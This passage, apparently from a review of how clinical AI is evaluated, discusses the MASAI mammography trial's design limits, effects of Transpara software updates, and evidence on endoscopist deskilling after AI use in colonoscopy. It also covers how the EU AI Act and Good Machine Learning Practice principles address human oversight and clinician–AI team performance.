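The study also did not vary explanations. The marks come closest to an explanation, because they show where the AI detected something suspicious, but there was no group of women whose radiologists saw the scores without the marks. The protocol would have allowed a comparison within the AI group. For scores of 8 and above, the radiologists saw the score and read the images before the marks appeared. If they had recorded a decision at that point, the researchers could have counted how often the marks changed it for the better or worse. Lång and colleagues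 report only the final decisions.

No randomised trial in routine care seems to have compared giving clinicians the same AI advice with and without an explanation. *Augmentation or erosion?* is based on searches up to August 2026, and none of its nine main studies made this comparison with real patients. It selected studies by judgement, so it could have missed one. The Copenhagen trial of cardiac arrest alerts took place in live care, but its alerts came without explanations.

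Such a trial would be fairly simple to design. A screening programme could show every radiologist the scores and randomly decide, for each woman, whether the marks appear. But the trial would have to be very large, because radiologists find so few cancers per 1,000 women.

### The same radiologists in both groups

In *Randomized Controlled Trials in Medical AI*, Konstantin Genin and Thomas Grote (2021) discuss the concern that existing studies overestimate the clinical benefits of AI. They welcome calls for more and better randomised trials, but argue that trials of AI create their own methodological problems, which researchers have seldom discussed.

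MASAI has several of these problems. The researchers randomised women, but the AI's advice acted on the radiologists, unlike a drug, which acts on the patient who takes it. The same 16 radiologists read for both groups, and before each session a radiologist rolled a die to decide which group's images to read. This is a good way to stop the best radiologists from ending up in one group, but whatever a radiologist learns from the AI stays with them when they read without it.

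If working with the AI had taught the radiologists to spot subtler cancers, they would have found more in the standard group too, and the trial would have underestimated the AI's benefit. If it had made them less attentive when reading without it, the trial would have overestimated the benefit. The detection rate in the standard group was about the same as in the screening programme before the trial, so there is no sign of a large effect in either direction. Assigning different radiologists to each group would avoid the problem but require many more of them.

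The number of radiologists also limits how widely the results apply. With over 100,000 women, the estimates are fairly precise for these 16 radiologists, but they all worked at one site, and 14 had more than five years' experience in breast imaging. Data from another 100,000 women screened by the same radiologists would reveal little about how newly qualified radiologists would do with the same AI.

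Finally, the radiologists inevitably knew which group each woman was in. Radiologists who know that a trial is measuring their work with an AI may take more care than they would in routine practice two years later. Lång and colleagues also worry that good results could lead radiologists to rely too much on the AI over time.

### Software updates

MASAI tested version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares this version with version 2.1 on past mammograms. Version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers detected at screening, and version 1.7 to 87.1%. The two versions barely differed on interval cancers (44.5% and 45.0%).

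Under MASAI's protocol, the update would send more of the detectable cancers to two radiologists. But cancers would become even rarer among examinations with lower scores, and radiologists might grow less careful with those. The comparison covers only the AI's scores, so it can't show whether this would happen.

Lång and colleagues plan to keep the trial's mammograms so that they can run newer versions of the AI on them. They can then see how the AI's output changes and estimate the effect on screening. But the radiologists made their recorded decisions in response to the old output, so finding out how they respond to the new output requires new readings.

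Moving to another population can have a similar effect. The developers calibrated Transpara so that about a tenth of examinations would get each score, but in MASAI only 7% got a 10. A hospital elsewhere that used the same protocol and software could have a different share of double readings, and therefore a different workload.

### Colonoscopy without AI, before and after

Clinicians may also change after years of working with an AI, even if the software stays the same. Colonoscopy is a good place to study this. The endoscopist searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and an AI can draw a box around suspected ones on the screen in real time. In a meta-analysis of randomised trials cited by Zhou (2025) in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 44.7% of colonoscopies with such an AI and in 36.7% without it.

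Zhou's article critically summarises a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues on how endoscopists perform without AI once they are used to it. Four Polish centres introduced an AI in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Each of the 19 endoscopists had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

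| Colonoscopies without AI | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number | 795 | 648 |
| At least one adenoma found | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Average adenomas found | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Average advanced adenomas found | 0.062 | 0.063 |

The detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for age, sex and other factors, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times as high as before (0.53 to 0.89). The average number of adenomas fell by a fifth, but this was not quite statistically significant (P = 0.07). The average number of advanced adenomas did not change.

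This fits the idea that the endoscopists had lost some skill or attention, but an observational comparison can't establish it. Nobody knows how many adenomas the patients had, so a lower detection rate could mean that endoscopists missed more or that there were fewer to find. The patients in the two periods differed somewhat. The share of men rose from 38% to 45%, which would tend to raise the detection rate because endoscopists find adenomas more often in men, but other differences may have gone unrecorded. Zhou also points out that the study doesn't report how long the endoscopists spent examining the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find, and that it is unclear whether patients were assigned to colonoscopy without AI purely by chance.

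The endoscopists may also have been busier. According to The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*, they found adenomas in 186 of 734 colonoscopies with the AI (25.3%). Adding the 648 without it gives 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, compared with 795 in the earlier one. If these counts reflect the endoscopists' workload, tiredness or haste could explain part of the fall. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against attributing the result to AI alone.

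The 25.3% matters for how researchers judge an AI's benefit. In the later period, endoscopists did 2.9 points better with the AI than without it, but 3.1 points worse than they had done alone before it was introduced. Either difference could be due to chance. But if endoscopists did worse without the AI because they had lost skill, a trial that began after the AI's introduction would have measured its benefit against a baseline that the AI had lowered. Budzyń and colleagues ask whether this happened in earlier colonoscopy trials. Zhou replies that answering this would require knowing whether the endoscopists in each trial's control group had used an AI before.

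### After the AI is gone

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before the AI was introduced, while it was in use, and after it was removed. They counted the colonoscopies in which an endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more (a polyp is a growth that may or may not be an adenoma).

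| Endoscopists | Before | With AI | After removal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped only the inexperienced endoscopists. For the experienced ones, the odds of finding such a polyp after the AI was removed were 0.93 times as high as before (0.76 to 1.12), without adjustment for differences between patients. This interval excludes a fall as large as the Polish estimate, but the two studies counted different things and the Norwegian one left out the smallest polyps.

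Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be right. The Polish endoscopists were still using the AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so unaided detection might drop while endoscopists are using AI and recover after they stop. The experienced Norwegians may also have relied little on the AI, since it made no difference to what they found. If so, they had little reason to lose skill by using it.

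The inexperienced endoscopists are harder to assess. They kept gaining experience over the average of 17 months between the first and last phases, which could have hidden a loss. Three of them performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

To measure the effect, researchers could randomly assign endoscopists to work with or without an AI for a year and test everyone on days without it, at the start, during the year and some months after the AI is removed. Neither colonoscopy study varied explanations. Adding a group that receives them would also test Lim and colleagues' expectation that doctors who engage with an AI's reasons keep up their skills.

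### What regulators require

The European Union's AI Act classifies most AI for diagnosis as high-risk, because it is a medical device that an outside body has to assess. The Act's requirements on accuracy and robustness are in Article 15, and those on human oversight are in Article 14.

Article 15 requires a high-risk system to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently throughout its life. Its instructions must state how accurate it is and by which measure. It must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise when people interact with it. These requirements apply to the AI system, so a manufacturer of a melanoma system could report its sensitivity and specificity on stored photographs without showing how dermatologists make decisions with it.

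Article 14 regulates how a system is designed for its user, but it doesn't require anyone to measure the user's decisions. The system must enable the people who oversee it to understand what it can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and remain aware of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough, since the physicians in Pakistan still over-relied on wrong advice after 20 hours of training. Explanations can count towards the requirement for correct interpretation, but the article sets no test of whether they help users reject wrong outputs.

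According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. Those laws separately require clinical evidence for a device, so a regulator could also use them to ask about clinicians' decisions.

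Guidance from device regulators comes closer to Ferrario and Loi's proposal. In 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration, Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency published ten guiding principles, *Good Machine Learning Practice for Medical Device Development*. The seventh emphasizes the performance of the "human-AI team" rather than the model in isolation, and mentions how well people can interpret the model's outputs. The eighth lists use by this team among the factors to consider when planning tests.

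| | Accuracy | Robustness | The user |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Of the AI, stated in its instructions | Of the AI, to errors and faults | A possible source of errors |
| AI Act, Article 14 | No measure | No measure | Must be able to understand, interpret and override the AI |
| Good machine learning practice, principles 7 and 8 | Emphasis on the team's performance | Testing under clinically relevant conditions | Part of what developers should assess |

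The principles are not binding and don't specify a measure, a baseline or a minimum result. A manufacturer could follow them by running anything from a trial like MASAI to a small study of clinicians reading selected images. Ferrario and colleagues' 2026 checklist is more specific because it includes the errors of the user, the AI and the pair. But neither the principles nor the two articles require a manufacturer that supplies explanations to test whether clinicians decide better with the explanations than with the same AI output alone.
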